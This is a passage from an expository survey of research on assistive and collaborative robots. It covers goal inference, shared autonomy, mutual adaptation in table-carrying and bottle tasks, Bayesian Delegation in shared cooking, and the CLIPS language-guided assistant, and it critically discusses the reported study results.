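Fern and colleagues tested two assistants in two simple computer games, each played by 12 computer science graduate students. In the doorman game, the student crossed a grid of 49 squares to fetch wood, food or gold and had to open a door to leave each square. The assistant could open one door in advance. In the kitchen game, the student prepared one of eight dishes from ingredients on two shelves. The assistant could do anything except put ingredients back on the shelf or pour them, an action nobody could undo.

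One of the two assistants valued an action by assuming that its help would continue until the end. The other assumed that it would help once and the person would then finish alone.

| Game | What the assistant assumed about later help | Fewest actions alone | Actions with assistant | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorman | Help continues | 882 | 435 | 51% |
| Doorman | The person finishes alone | 750 | 339 | 55% |
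| Kitchen | Help continues | 3,175 | 1,458 | 54% |
| Kitchen | The person finishes alone | 3,188 | 1,175 | 64% |

In the doorman game, opening doors at random would have saved 25%. An assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%, and could not have saved everything because the student always opened the first door. The students never played without an assistant. The savings are measured against a perfect player working alone, so they are probably underestimates for real people.

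The better kitchen assistant started helping earlier, while the other tended to wait until one dish was much more likely than the rest. Their different assumptions about later help probably explain this. The assistant that waited expected to know the goal on the next turn and to keep helping from then on, so it had little to lose by waiting. The better one valued each action as if it were its only chance to help, which gave it more reason to act at once.

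Some students were flexible about their route, but others kept to a fixed path whichever doors the assistant opened. A student who ignores an open door on an equally short route breaks the proof's first condition, and an assistant that followed the proof's method would wrongly rule out the student's real goal. The assistant in the experiment used a noisy model, so when a student ignored an open door, it treated the real goal as less likely but did not rule it out. It still saved about half of the actions when students took poor routes, and students said they liked its tolerance. Later experiments on people carrying a table with a robot included this difference between stubborn and flexible partners in the model.

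Fern and colleagues also tested simulated doorman players built from the students' recorded actions. Searching three steps ahead raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but increased the time per decision from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the simulated kitchen, looking ahead made no significant difference. The doorman gain may be overstated, because the search used the same model that produced the simulated player's moves.

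Fern and colleagues tested their assistant on 810 recorded requests to open or save a file, with a simulated user who accepted any suggested folder that shortened the route to the right one. The assistant needed an average of 1.23 clicks per request, compared with 1.37 for an existing folder predictor and 2.6 for the Windows default. It did better partly because it considered folders the user had never opened, and partly because it revised its suggestions when the user ignored them. The existing predictor made one set of suggestions and did not revise it.

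### Helping before the goal is certain

The same weighted average can guide a robot arm. In *shared autonomy*, a person steers a robot with, say, a joystick, and the robot adds its own movements. Many earlier systems first predicted the most likely goal and then added help towards it, often in proportion to their confidence in the prediction. On a crowded table, such a system may give little help until the robot's hand is close to one object. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) designed a robot that helps with all the possible goals at once.

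Their model of the user starts from whole sequences of positions and joystick inputs, written ξ:

p(ξ | g) ∝ exp(−C_g(ξ)),

where C_g(ξ) is the total cost of the sequence for someone with goal g. A sequence that costs one unit more is about 2.7 times less likely. This is called a *maximum-entropy* model, and it implies a probability for each single input u at position x:

π(u | x, g) = exp(V_g(x) − Q_g(x, u)).

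Here Q_g is the cost of making that input and continuing from there, and V_g is the corresponding cost over all possible inputs. The formula is a Boltzmann planner with β = 1 and costs in place of rewards, except that both costs include every possible continuation, with low-cost ones weighted most. In the experiment, Javdani and colleagues replaced both costs with the cost of the best continuation, which is faster to compute.

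The robot updates its belief by multiplying the probabilities of the joystick inputs, and it ignores the movement of the arm. Otherwise it could move the arm towards a cup, observe the arm getting closer, and become more confident that the person wanted the cup.

The robot then averages the costs of each movement over the possible goals. If three objects stand on a table in front of the arm, moving forward brings it closer to all of them, so the robot can start forward before the person has touched the joystick. When the hand is directly between two objects, no movement helps with both, and the robot assists more only as one goal becomes more likely. Another term in the cost penalizes departures from the person's command.

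*Hindsight optimisation* is named for its short-sighted assumption that the goal will become known after the next step. Javdani and colleagues consider this reasonable for shared autonomy because the person keeps supplying inputs anyway and would probably find constant questions frustrating. When estimating the value of each movement, the method also assumes that the person will stop steering and let the robot finish. An error in the user model can therefore distort the robot's belief about the goal but not the estimated value of helping with it.

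Ten people with experience in robotics tried this method and a version of the older blending method. With each system, they used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once each. The new method was significantly faster and needed significantly less input. However, when participants rated on a seven-point scale whether they would like to use each system, the new method averaged 4.1 and blending averaged 4.9. When they chose between the two on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the new method), the average was 2.9. Neither preference result was statistically significant, and ten people are too few to show which method users prefer. Participants also reported feeling more in control with blending.

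The recorded movements suggest that the user model fell short because it assumes people ignore the assistance. Some people who liked the new method came to rely on it, letting the robot do most of the moving and making only small corrections. One never steered along one of the three axes because the robot always moved the right way along it.

People who preferred blending often pushed against the robot. For one of them, Javdani and colleagues calculated what the robot would have done if it had known the goal, and the person's inputs sometimes opposed those actions too. Better goal inference would not have solved this, because the person wanted to reach the object in a different way. A model whose only fixed part is the object cannot represent that preference.

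Users' preferences also depend on the task. In a longer follow-up, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), the method beat a predict-then-act system on every objective measure in two steering tasks. Users significantly preferred it in the eating task, the more complex of the two, but individual preferences varied widely.

### Predicting a partner's next task

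An assistant can also use an early guess about the person's goal to avoid duplicating work. In Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, a person and a virtual robot share tasks scattered across a screen. Either partner can do some tasks alone, but others need both. If the robot can predict where the person is heading, it can go somewhere else or arrive in time to help.

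The robot infers the person's next task from their movement, using a Boltzmann formula that makes a step more likely the closer it brings the person to that task. It then assigns the person this task first, plans the fastest way to divide the remaining work, and assumes that the person will follow the plan. If they don't, it plans again. The goal is therefore fixed only until the person reaches the next task. The assumption that the person plans alone also applies only to that movement, because the plan for the remaining work accounts for both partners.

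Liu and colleagues compared three kinds of robot. A fixed robot kept to its original plan unless that became impossible. A reactive robot replanned each time the person reached a task, and a predictive robot replanned while the person was still moving. The predictive robot knew the chosen task immediately for half of the participants and had to infer it from movement for the rest.

The analysis covered 196 people recruited online, who each completed 45 rounds of five or six tasks. The reactive robot finished a round an average of 0.52 seconds faster than the fixed one. The predictive robot saved another 0.69 seconds when it knew the task and 0.47 seconds when it had to infer it. Participants preferred the predictive robots, and this preference grew with experience. On a seven-point scale, they rated the inferring robot 0.91 points above the reactive one for qualities such as trustworthiness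 and helpfulness.

The inferring robot was wrong about the person's next task roughly 27% of the time, with averages for individual layouts ranging from 15% to 41%. Liu and colleagues were surprised by how little these errors hurt the team's performance. One possible reason is that a wrong guess does little harm if the robot can abandon it before travelling far.

However, participants only clicked on the task they wanted, and the program then moved their character along a preset curve. The curve first swung to one side so that the robot would sometimes guess wrongly. The 27% error rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the robot would interpret real human motion, although the choices and preferences were the participants' own. Earlier simulations of the same method used an additive mixture with a uniform default, in which the simulated person took the best action with some fixed probability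 and otherwise acted at random.

### When the person changes their mind

Fern and colleagues named changing intentions as an important topic for future work. The kitchen example shows the problem. If the person takes four steps towards tea, each nine times as likely from a tea drinker as from a coffee drinker, the odds on tea become 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. If the person then decides on coffee, they must take four steps towards coffee before the robot considers the two drinks equally likely again, and a fifth before it is 90% confident of coffee.

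A simple remedy is to allow for a change of goal before every action. If the robot assumes a 5% chance that the person has just switched drinks, the same four steps make it 99.3% confident of tea. One step towards coffee then raises the probability of coffee to 35%, and a second raises it to 84%. But a single slip by someone who still wants tea also shifts the robot's belief much further.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *I've Changed My Mind* that such filters rely too heavily on the latest actions. A cook who gives up on a salad may still need the vegetables for a stew, so the robot has to work out which earlier actions still matter. Their robot has a list of recipes and a *policy bank*, a large collection of action sequences that would complete each recipe. It checks whether the person's actions so far fit any sequence for a single recipe. If the person fetches lettuce and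 then chocolate chips, and no recipe uses both, the robot concludes that the goal has changed.

The robot then shortens the action history until the remaining actions and the latest one fit a single recipe. It first discards the actions that appear in the fewest recipes, so lettuce goes before a serving spoon. It keeps up to three such histories and plans for all of them. As long as one of them still fits a recipe, the robot cannot tell whether the person has switched again.

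Ghose and colleagues tested the method on simulated cooks with 30 recipes, which gives 870 possible switches from one recipe to another. Some cooks kept one goal, some switched once, and others switched once and had a 10% chance of a mistake at each step. When cooks switched, the method stopped making wrong guesses earlier than all three rival methods. When they kept one goal, it did about as well as its main rival, a Bayesian filter that allows for changes.

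The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from detecting changes, because the new robot also chose actions that encouraged the cook to reveal the goal, while the Bayesian filter only watched. The other two rivals tried to draw out the goal, but they had no way to handle a change and did poorly after one. Seeking information was therefore not enough on its own, but the comparison included no robot that detected changes while only watching.

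The only human partner was one of the researchers, who worked with a physical robot in a single demonstration. The researcher began making a berry smoothie, then switched to a fruit parfait after the berries were out, the blender was on, and the robot had fetched yogurt and a glass. The robot detected the change when the researcher put the yogurt into the glass instead of the blender. The method also requires a complete list of possible goals, strict turn-taking and no repeated actions, conditions that a real kitchen rarely meets.

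### Actions that reveal a goal

The short-sighted rule gives an assistant no reason to seek information, although some moments reveal much more than others. Tea drinkers and coffee drinkers both walk through the kitchen door, and only at the shelf do they act differently. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, call such situations *critical decision points*. To find them, their robot adds up the disagreement between the predicted next actions for every pair of goals:

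M(s) = Σ D(π_i(· | s), π_j(· | s)), with the sum running over all pairs of goals i and j,

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A situation counts as a critical decision point if M exceeds a chosen threshold. One possible measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. At the door, where both kinds of drinker do the same thing, the distance is 0. At the shelf, where they reach left with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, it is 0.80.

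The robot searches several turns ahead for actions that advance the task and also lead to a point where the person's next action will reveal their goal. Suppose the ingredients on the counter would suit either a salad or a stew. If the robot puts something into the pan, it may spoil a salad. If it fetches the last shared ingredient instead, the person has to choose between the bowl and the pan, and where they add the kale shows which dish they want. The robot takes the steps that many recipes share and leaves the more informative ones to the person.

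This method identified goals earlier and more accurately than the comparison methods in simulated cooking and hide-and-seek. Ghose and colleagues also demonstrated it on physical robots. But it assumes that the person never changes goals during the task, and an earlier version was among the methods that did poorly in the 2025 simulations when cooks switched goals.

In the salad example, one action both helps the person and reveals their goal, but these two aims can conflict. Shen, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition*, note that a helper may predict someone's goal better by staying close to them but help more by going elsewhere. Their grid world has locked doors and coloured keys. In one example, a character heading for a red square would need 17 steps alone, because it has to fetch a blue key and open a blue door. After a few steps, the helper's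 estimate that the red square is the goal rises from 50% to about 80%. The helper goes to fetch the key while still unsure and opens the door, which cuts the journey to 11 steps.

Shen and colleagues choose the helper's action by averaging the steps saved over the current belief, much as Fern and colleagues did. This rule lets the helper act under uncertainty, but it has no separate term for information. The 2026 cooking robot has one, with a weight that its designers had to tune. Too much weight would keep a helper watching when it should be fetching the key, and too little could send it to the wrong door.

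Shen and colleagues criticise Fern and colleagues' earlier work for limiting the helper to small bonuses that leave the task unchanged. This is true of the restricted game used in the regret proof, but in the kitchen game the assistant moved ingredients, and the students could not ignore what it did. The helper in the grid world also changes the shared surroundings. Whenever a key or door changes, the helper calculates new plans for the character and carries its existing belief forward.

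Shen and colleagues report significant improvements over existing methods in grid-world simulations, all with a fixed goal. The character replans once a door is open, but the helper judges its movements against the best route for someone working alone. A person who expected help might go straight to the locked blue door and wait. The helper would treat this as a detour from the solo route, and so as weaker evidence that the red square is the goal than walking to the key would be.

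## Carrying a table together: keeping one's own way or adapting to the robot

A person and a robot carrying a table out of a room share a goal, but they may disagree about which way to turn the table. If they turn it so that the robot faces the door, the robot's sensor has a clear view of the exit and the team is less likely to hit something. The person doesn't know this and may start turning the table the other way. When the two push in opposite directions, the table stays where it is, so the robot needs to find out whether the person will switch to its direction.

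### Modes, memory and adaptability

In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (2016), Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues describe such a partner with the *Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model*. The person follows a *mode*, a complete way of doing the joint task that specifies what both partners do in each situation. The table task has two modes, one for each direction of turning. At every step the person sees which mode the robot seems to be following. They switch to it with probability α, their *adaptability*, and otherwise keep to their own:

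π(a | s) = (1 − α)·π_own(a | s) + α·π_robot(a | s),

where π_own and π_robot give the person's part in the two modes. Someone with α = 0 never gives way, and someone with α = 1 switches as soon as they notice the disagreement. Each person has a single value of α, which the robot doesn't know at the start. The model also leaves a small probability for actions that fit neither mode.

The *memory length*, k, is the number of past steps the person considers. Their own mode is the one they followed most often over those k steps, and they judge the robot's mode the same way. The short memory reflects Herbert Simon's bounded rationality, the idea that people often lack the time and mental capacity for perfectly rational decisions. It also keeps the robot's planning manageable, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with k.

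### When the robot insists and when it gives way

The robot in the table task considers five values of α and starts by treating them as equally likely. The first disagreement provides no evidence, because the person has not yet seen what the robot will do. After that, the robot multiplies its belief in each value by 1 − α if the person insists, or by α if the person switches, and rescales. The table shows the resulting beliefs, ignoring the small probability of stray actions. The last column is the average of α, which is also the probability that the person will switch at the next disagreement.

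| What the person has done | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Average α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing informative yet | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Insisted once | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Insisted twice | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Switched at once | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Insisted once, then switched | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |

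Once the partners agree, the belief stops changing.

The robot then has to weigh a better result against wasted time. Suppose the team earns 10 for leaving with the robot facing the door and 8 for leaving the other way round, and every wasted step cuts the reward by a tenth. If the robot gives way now, and this ends the disagreement, the team earns 8. If it insists for one more step before giving way, the team earns 10 when the person switches and 7.2 when they don't. Insisting is better only if the chance of a switch is above 29%. The robot therefore insists at first, when the chance is 50%, and gives way after one refusal, when the chance has fallen to 25%. If leaving the other way round earned only 5, the threshold would be 9% and the robot would keep insisting until the fourth refusal.

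The choice of k matters when both partners change their minds at once, like two pedestrians who keep stepping to the same side. Suppose the person insists once, then switches just as the robot gives way, then switches back. With k = 1, the robot compares the switch back only with the previous step, when the robot was following the person's original way. The person therefore seems to be copying the robot, and the average α rises from 0.50 to 0.58. With k = 3, the robot still counts the original way as the person's own, so it treats the switch back as a refusal and the average falls to 0.43. In a pilot study with 30 people and k = 1, this back-and-forth occurred in 23% of cases, and some participants were strongly dissatisfied. Nikolaidis and colleagues used k = 3 in the main study.

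### The table-carrying study

In the main study, 69 participants worked online with a simulated version of a robot called HERB. They clicked buttons to turn the table and watched a video of the result. The instructions made the worse direction look shorter, and the researchers excluded anyone who still preferred the robot's direction, since those participants had nothing to adapt to.

One group worked with a robot that used the adaptation model. A second worked with a robot that always turned the table its own way. The third did *cross-training*, in which the person and the robot swap roles so that the robot can learn what the person wants it to do.

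With the adaptive robot, 57% of participants ended up turning the table the robot's way, compared with 26% after cross-training. Everyone with the fixed robot did, because the table would not move otherwise. Participants rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the fixed one, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.048). They were not significantly more satisfied with it. The adaptive robot's ratings for trustworthiness, collaboration and the quality of its actions were no worse than those after cross-training, within a margin of half a point on a five-point scale.

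These results show that the robot's strategy worked, but they are weaker evidence for the model of the person. A robot that always insisted for two steps and then gave way might have done as well, but the study didn't test one. The participants' comments also suggest that some were doing more than copying the robot. Several who switched guessed at a reason for its behaviour, for example that it might be unable to move backwards.

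### Is adaptability a stable trait?

If α is a property of the person, someone who refuses to adapt once should usually refuse again. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, tested this by having 43 people do the table task in two parts. The robot started the second part without what it had learned about them in the first. Everyone who had adapted in the first part kept to the robot's way in the second, and only 13% of those who had refused switched. The researchers had expected more to switch, because they thought people would come to trust a robot that had given way to them. Trust did rise among the people who had refused, but so did their confidence that their own way would work.

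Adaptability carried over less well to a different task. Another 58 people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway, where both started on the same side. Of those who had refused to adapt with the table, 79% refused again, while only half of those who had adapted did so again. Behaviour in the first task explained about 12% of the variation in the second.

Many of the people who refused twice said they expected HERB to give way because it had done so before. They were using their memory of an earlier task, well beyond the last three steps, to predict how the robot would react. Among those who adapted with the table but not in the hallway, 29% said they were on the correct side because people should walk on the right. A refusal in the hallway could therefore come from stubbornness, a prediction that the robot would give way, or a social convention, and the model represents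 all three as a low α.

### Two bottles and a joystick

When two partners carry a table, the robot has a practical reason to give way, because the job cannot continue until they agree. A robot arm steered by joystick, however, can ignore its user and still finish, so in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017) added a penalty for disagreement. The robot received a reward of 11 for reaching the better of two bottles and 10 for reaching the other, and it lost 0.32 for each step of open disagreement. About three such steps cancel the one-point advantage of the better bottle.

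The user's goal is also harder to infer here, since someone pushing the joystick forward could be heading for either bottle. The robot keeps a joint belief about the goal and α. Javdani and colleagues' method for the same kind of arm treats the user's choice of object as fixed and correct, whereas this robot accounts for the possibility that the user will change it in response to the arm's movements. The robot often starts by moving straight ahead and observes whether the user follows or keeps pushing to one side.

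Fifty-one people each cleared the table three times with a real robot arm. In one group the arm used the adaptation model (adaptive), in another it always helped with the user's choice (obedient), and in the third it always went for the other bottle (fixed). With the adaptive arm, nine of 16 participants went to the robot's preferred bottle in the final trial, against their initial preference, and 12 did so at least once. Only two of the 17 people with the obedient arm ever changed bottles. The average reward was highest with the fixed arm, lower with the adaptive arm and lowest with the obedient arm.

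Participants rated their trust in the adaptive arm at 3.94 out of 5. This was significantly higher than the rating for the fixed arm and not significantly different from the rating for the obedient arm, although a study with about 17 people per group could easily miss a moderate difference. The researchers report telling the adaptive and obedient groups that the robot had a mind of its own and might not follow their inputs. The comparison with the fixed arm is weaker because they mention no such warning for the fixed group, whose robot ignored its users most.

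To measure performance, the researchers asked each participant which bottle they wanted first and then defined the other one as better. This was meant to imitate a case where, say, one bottle is too heavy, but nothing was wrong with the bottle the participant had picked. A higher score therefore means more people gave way to the robot, and the study could not show whether giving way was wise.

### Responding to a partner instead of planning

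The formula for the next action resembles the additive mixture of habit and planning, with the person's own mode as the default and 1 − α in place of ν. However, it contains neither β nor Q and does not compare outcomes, so the person is as likely to switch to a worse mode as to a better one, even though they may have planned their own mode carefully. A switch can also last, because the robot's mode becomes the person's own once they have followed it for most of the steps they remember, whereas in the additive mixture a moment of planning does not change the habit.

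In a later model, presented in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), the person has a reason to change. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues assume that the person chooses the best response to the robot's action, but may be wrong about what the robot can do. After seeing the result, the person learns the true rewards for that action with some probability, but learns nothing about the robot's other actions. In the earlier model, by contrast, the person adopted the robot's whole way of working or none of it.

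They tested this in another table-clearing task, with 60 participants and three rounds. The robot could not lift the farther of two bottles unless the person emptied it first, and participants didn't know this. A robot using the new model tried to pick up both bottles in the first round and deliberately failed, so that the person would see the problem. A comparison robot, which assumed that people learn everything at once, started with the nearer bottle. When the robot had to work out for itself whether the person had learned, six of the comparison robot's ten partners failed to empty the farther bottle in the next round, and the deliberate failure raised the total reward by 42%. The increase was 52% when the experimenter asked participants what they had learned and told the robot.

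This study also compared the model's predictions with behaviour. The robot assumed that 90% of people would learn to empty the bottle after one failure. In fact 73% did, and everyone had learned by the third round.

Nikolaidis had earlier worked on robots that only follow a person's preferences. Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, sorted people into types from recorded demonstrations. Eighteen people placed screws and showed how they wanted a robot to drill them. An algorithm grouped the sequences by which actions tended to follow which, without being told how many groups to find, and then learned a reward function for each group. It found two types of people, those who wanted every screw in place before any drilling and those who wanted each screw drilled straight away. The groups agreed with an expert's labels 96.5% of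 the time. The robot adapts to a person's type, which the model assumes is fixed, so the model can't represent a person who adapts to the robot.

### When a person has good reason to refuse

The main objection to guiding people by their adaptability, which measures how readily they give way, is that they may give way even when they have an excellent reason not to. The expert called the two drilling types "safe" and "efficient". Suppose a robot values speed and treats the efficient type, drilling each screw as soon as it is placed, as the better mode. A worker may want all the screws in first to keep their hands away from a running drill. If that worker is obliging, the robot will infer a high α and continue with its own mode.

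In an assistance game, only the human knows the reward, so the robot has reason to treat a refusal as information about what is good. In the adaptation model, by contrast, the robot knows the reward and assumes the person is missing something. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, defend this by arguing that robots increasingly have information that their partners lack. The robot's sensor does give it such information in the table task, but a designer has to be sure of this advantage before the robot starts to insist.

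To reduce the danger of overriding people, the robot complies with anyone who holds firm, because a robot that always insists may lose its partner's trust, and people may stop using it. This protects stubborn people better than obliging ones, but not completely. In simulations of the joystick task, users with α = 0 sometimes ended up at the robot's bottle, because they had pushed straight ahead at first and the arm was already close to it by the time the robot recognised their stubbornness. The strength of the protection also depends on the penalty the designer chooses, and without the penalty the arm always goes its own way.

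High trust is also poor evidence that the robot has guided people well. In the repeated table task, people who trusted HERB more at first and were less sure of themselves were more likely to adapt. They are also the people least likely to resist a robot that is wrong. The deliberate failure with the heavy bottle partly avoids this problem, because it shows people why they should change and lets them decide.

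*Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (Mahmud, Li and Wang, 2025) keeps the earlier idea of stubbornness but lets the measure of it change during the task. The robot leads until the person's preferred path conflicts with its plan and the person's stubbornness passes a threshold, and then it follows. The study gathered feedback from 20 people but showed improved performance only in simulations.

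Other robots adapt without trying to change what the person does. In *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), 32 people did a painting task for seven rounds with each of four robots. They preferred the robots that adapted their movements in space, and reported that these got in the way less. None of the four tried to guide people towards a different method, so the study doesn't show how people would compare being guided with being adapted to.

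When interests conflict, people can take advantage of a robot that gives way. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) compared three controllers for a robot that had to merge into a person's lane. The controller designed to preserve trust received a median trust rating of 5, but participants learned that it would yield and took increasing advantage of it, much as people in the hallway stood their ground once they expected HERB to move. A controller designed only to influence people got them to yield, but its median trust rating was 2. A third, which adjusted its influence as it went, was about as effective and had a median rating of 3.

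## Partners who plan for both: shared cooking tasks and spoken instructions

Two people making a salad together usually take each other into account when they plan. One takes the tomatoes because she expects the other to take the lettuce, and she asks him for the bowl she will need in a minute, so a model of her has to plan for both of them.

### Dividing the work without talking

*Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu et al., 2020) introduces *Bayesian Delegation*, a method for cooks who cannot speak to each other. All the cooks know the recipe and want to finish it quickly, but each has to infer which part of the work the others have taken on.

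A recipe consists of subtasks, each of which brings two things together, such as a tomato and a knife, or a chopped tomato and a plate. An *allocation* gives every cook a subtask. If a tomato and a lettuce both need chopping, two cooks have four possible allocations: two in which they split the work and two in which both work on the same item. Each cook keeps a probability for every allocation and updates it after each move:

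P(allocation | moves so far) ∝ P(allocation) × Π π(a_i | s, T_i), with the product running over every move by every cook.

Here T_i is the subtask that the allocation gives to cook i, and π is a Boltzmann planner for that subtask.

The prior, P(allocation), rules out subtasks that nobody can start yet and favours those the cooks can finish soon. It adds up 1/V for the subtasks in the allocation, where V is the estimated effort needed to finish each one. A subtask with a V of 5 adds 0.2, and one with a V of 20 adds 0.05. The cooks recalculate the prior whenever someone finishes a subtask or a new one becomes possible.

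Suppose two cooks stand between a tomato on the left and a lettuce on the right, and all four allocations of cooks to ingredients start out equally likely. Each time step carries a penalty of 1, and moving adds 0.1. A step in the wrong direction wastes two moves, for a total penalty of 2.2. With β = 1.3, the value Wang and colleagues used, a cook who wants the tomato is exp(1.3 × 2.2), or about 17, times as likely to step left as one who wants the lettuce. If the first cook steps left while the second steps right, the probability that the first is going for the tomato and the second for the lettuce rises from 25% to 89%. The two allocations in which both cooks go for the same ingredient fall to about 5% each.

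Each cook then acts as if the most probable allocation were true. If the partner seems to be working on a different subtask, the cook predicts the partner's route and plans around it. If both seem to be working on the same subtask, the cook imagines a single planner controlling them both and carries out its own part of that plan. This lets two cooks pass a tomato across a counter without agreeing to beforehand.

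A cook using this method ignores its own intentions when it updates its beliefs. It works out its own job from the moves everyone can see, as an outside observer would. This helps the cooks reach similar beliefs, but it causes problems when one partner is an assistant that doesn't know the goal.

### Programs as partners, people as observers

Wang and colleagues tested the method in nine combinations of three kitchens and three recipes, with 20 runs of up to 100 steps for each combination. They compared it with four simpler methods. The table gives the average number of steps each method needed.

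| Type of cook | Two of the same type | Three of the same type | One paired with another type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 48.3 |
| Same prior, but never updates it | 37.6 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Updates, but starts with all allocations equal | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.8 |
| Never shares a subtask | 71.6 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| Ignores the partner and takes the quickest subtask | 71.1 | 75.9 | 63.4 |

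The two lowest-ranked types did badly partly because a counter divides one of the kitchens. Neither cook can finish a recipe there without passing items across the counter, and these two types cannot represent a shared task.

With two cooks, most of the advantage came from the prior. Cooks that never updated their beliefs were only 2.3 steps slower, a gap not much larger than the standard errors of 1.4 and 1.6. Updating was more useful with three cooks, and for a salad in the fully divided kitchen. A salad can be assembled in three different orders, and in the divided kitchen the cooks have to settle on the same one. Cooks that never updated sometimes got stuck, each holding an object that had to be combined with the other's and neither putting theirs down.

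With unfamiliar partners, Bayesian Delegation was hardly better than the version without the informed prior (48.3 steps against 48.8, with standard errors of about 0.8). One well-informed cook seems to be enough for a pair, because two cooks that started with all allocations equally likely needed about 50 steps, while a pair with one such cook and one Bayesian Delegation cook needed only 37. The partners in these tests were all programs, so the results do not show how well the method would work with a person.

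Forty-five people took part, only as observers. They watched six scenes of two cooks at work and rated how likely it was that the cooks were doing each possible subtask, separately or together. Each participant made 51 judgements. The method's probabilities correlated more closely with the average ratings than did the probabilities from any of the four simpler cooks. In one scene, a cook carries a chopped tomato to a counter, perhaps to plate it or to free their hands for the lettuce. A few steps later, plating becomes the more likely explanation, and a model that never updates its beliefs would miss the change.

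The journal version, *Too Many Cooks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), repeats the claim that the model never trained on human data. That is true of the planner, but Wang and colleagues chose β = 1.3 to fit the observers' answers. Fitting one number could not produce the whole match, but it makes the match less impressive as a prediction. The ratings also show how observers interpret teamwork, and people who are cooking might divide the work quite differently.

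### Instructions as part of a joint plan

If the cooks could talk, they would settle most of these doubts in a sentence. But people leave a lot unsaid because they expect the listener to infer it from the situation. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS that infers what was left out by treating the instruction as part of a joint plan for the speaker and the assistant.

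The person in this model has a goal that the assistant doesn't know, and makes a plan for both of them:

π(a_human, a_assistant | s) ∝ exp(−β·Q(s, a_human, a_assistant)).

Here Q is the expected cost of reaching the goal after that pair of actions, so the minus sign makes pairs with a lower Q more likely. The person carries out their half of the plan and expects the assistant to do the other half. Unlike a user who plans alone, this person may leave a key on the floor because the assistant is closer to it. The model also avoids an endless chain of guesses about what each partner thinks the other is thinking.

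Now and then the person says something. The model produces the sentence in three steps:

1. It runs the joint plan forward for a number of steps and keeps only the actions worth mentioning, such as picking up a key, handing it over or unlocking a door.
2. It picks a few of these at random to form a command in a simple formal language, for example "hand over a key, where the key is red".
3. A language model turns the command into ordinary English, guided by a short list of examples.

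The assistant runs these steps in reverse. It never asks the language model what the person meant. It lists the commands that could have come from each plan, and the language model scores how probable the actual sentence would be as a translation of each one. The probability of a sentence u under a plan is then

P(u | s, π) = Σ P(u | c) × P(c | s, π), with the sum running over all commands c.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used older base models, which were not trained further to follow instructions, because these models spread their probabilities more widely. OpenAI had withdrawn one of them by January 2024, so nobody can reproduce those results exactly.

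For each goal and plan, the assistant multiplies the prior by the probability of every sentence and every action by the person:

P(g, π | actions, words) ∝ P(g, π) × Π P(u_t | s_t, π) × P(a_human,t | s_t, π).

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deliberately leave the assistant's own actions out of this formula. They point out that earlier methods, including Bayesian Delegation, count both partners' actions as evidence. An assistant that did so might infer from its own inaction that the person wants something that requires no help. Javdani and colleagues left the robot arm's movement out of their calculation for a similar reason.

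The model assumes that people speak to communicate but move only to carry out a plan. It therefore avoids the errors that come from treating every action as deliberate teaching.

### Which red key?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS in a grid world called Doors, Keys & Gems. The person wants one of four gems, most behind locked doors. A key opens one door of its own colour and then disappears. The assistant can fetch keys and open doors but cannot pick up gems.

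In one problem the person asks for "the red key" when there are three. CLIPS concludes that they want Key 2, which they need to reach the yellow gem. The following numbers are invented to show how the inference works. Suppose the person has walked towards the yellow and blue gems, which is six times as likely if they want one of those as if they want the red or green gem. Suppose also that only the plans for the yellow and red gems require a red key from the assistant, and that this makes the sentence 20 times as likely under those plans. With equal priors, the probabilities are:

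| Goal | From movement alone | From the sentence alone | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Blue gem | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Red gem | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Green gem | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The movement and the sentence together nearly identify the goal, though neither does so alone. The planner distinguishes between the red keys, since only Key 2 belongs in a sensible plan for the yellow gem. The language model does not help with this choice, because the formal command specifies only the colour.

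The assistant then chooses the action with the lowest average cost over the possible goals, weighted by how probable each goal is. Suppose fetching Key 2 leads to a total cost of 10 if the person wants the yellow gem and 18 if they want the red one, while fetching Key 4 leads to costs of 16 and 12. For each of the other two gems, the cost is 15 with either key. The weighted average is about 11.3 for Key 2 and 15.4 for Key 4, so the assistant fetches Key 2.

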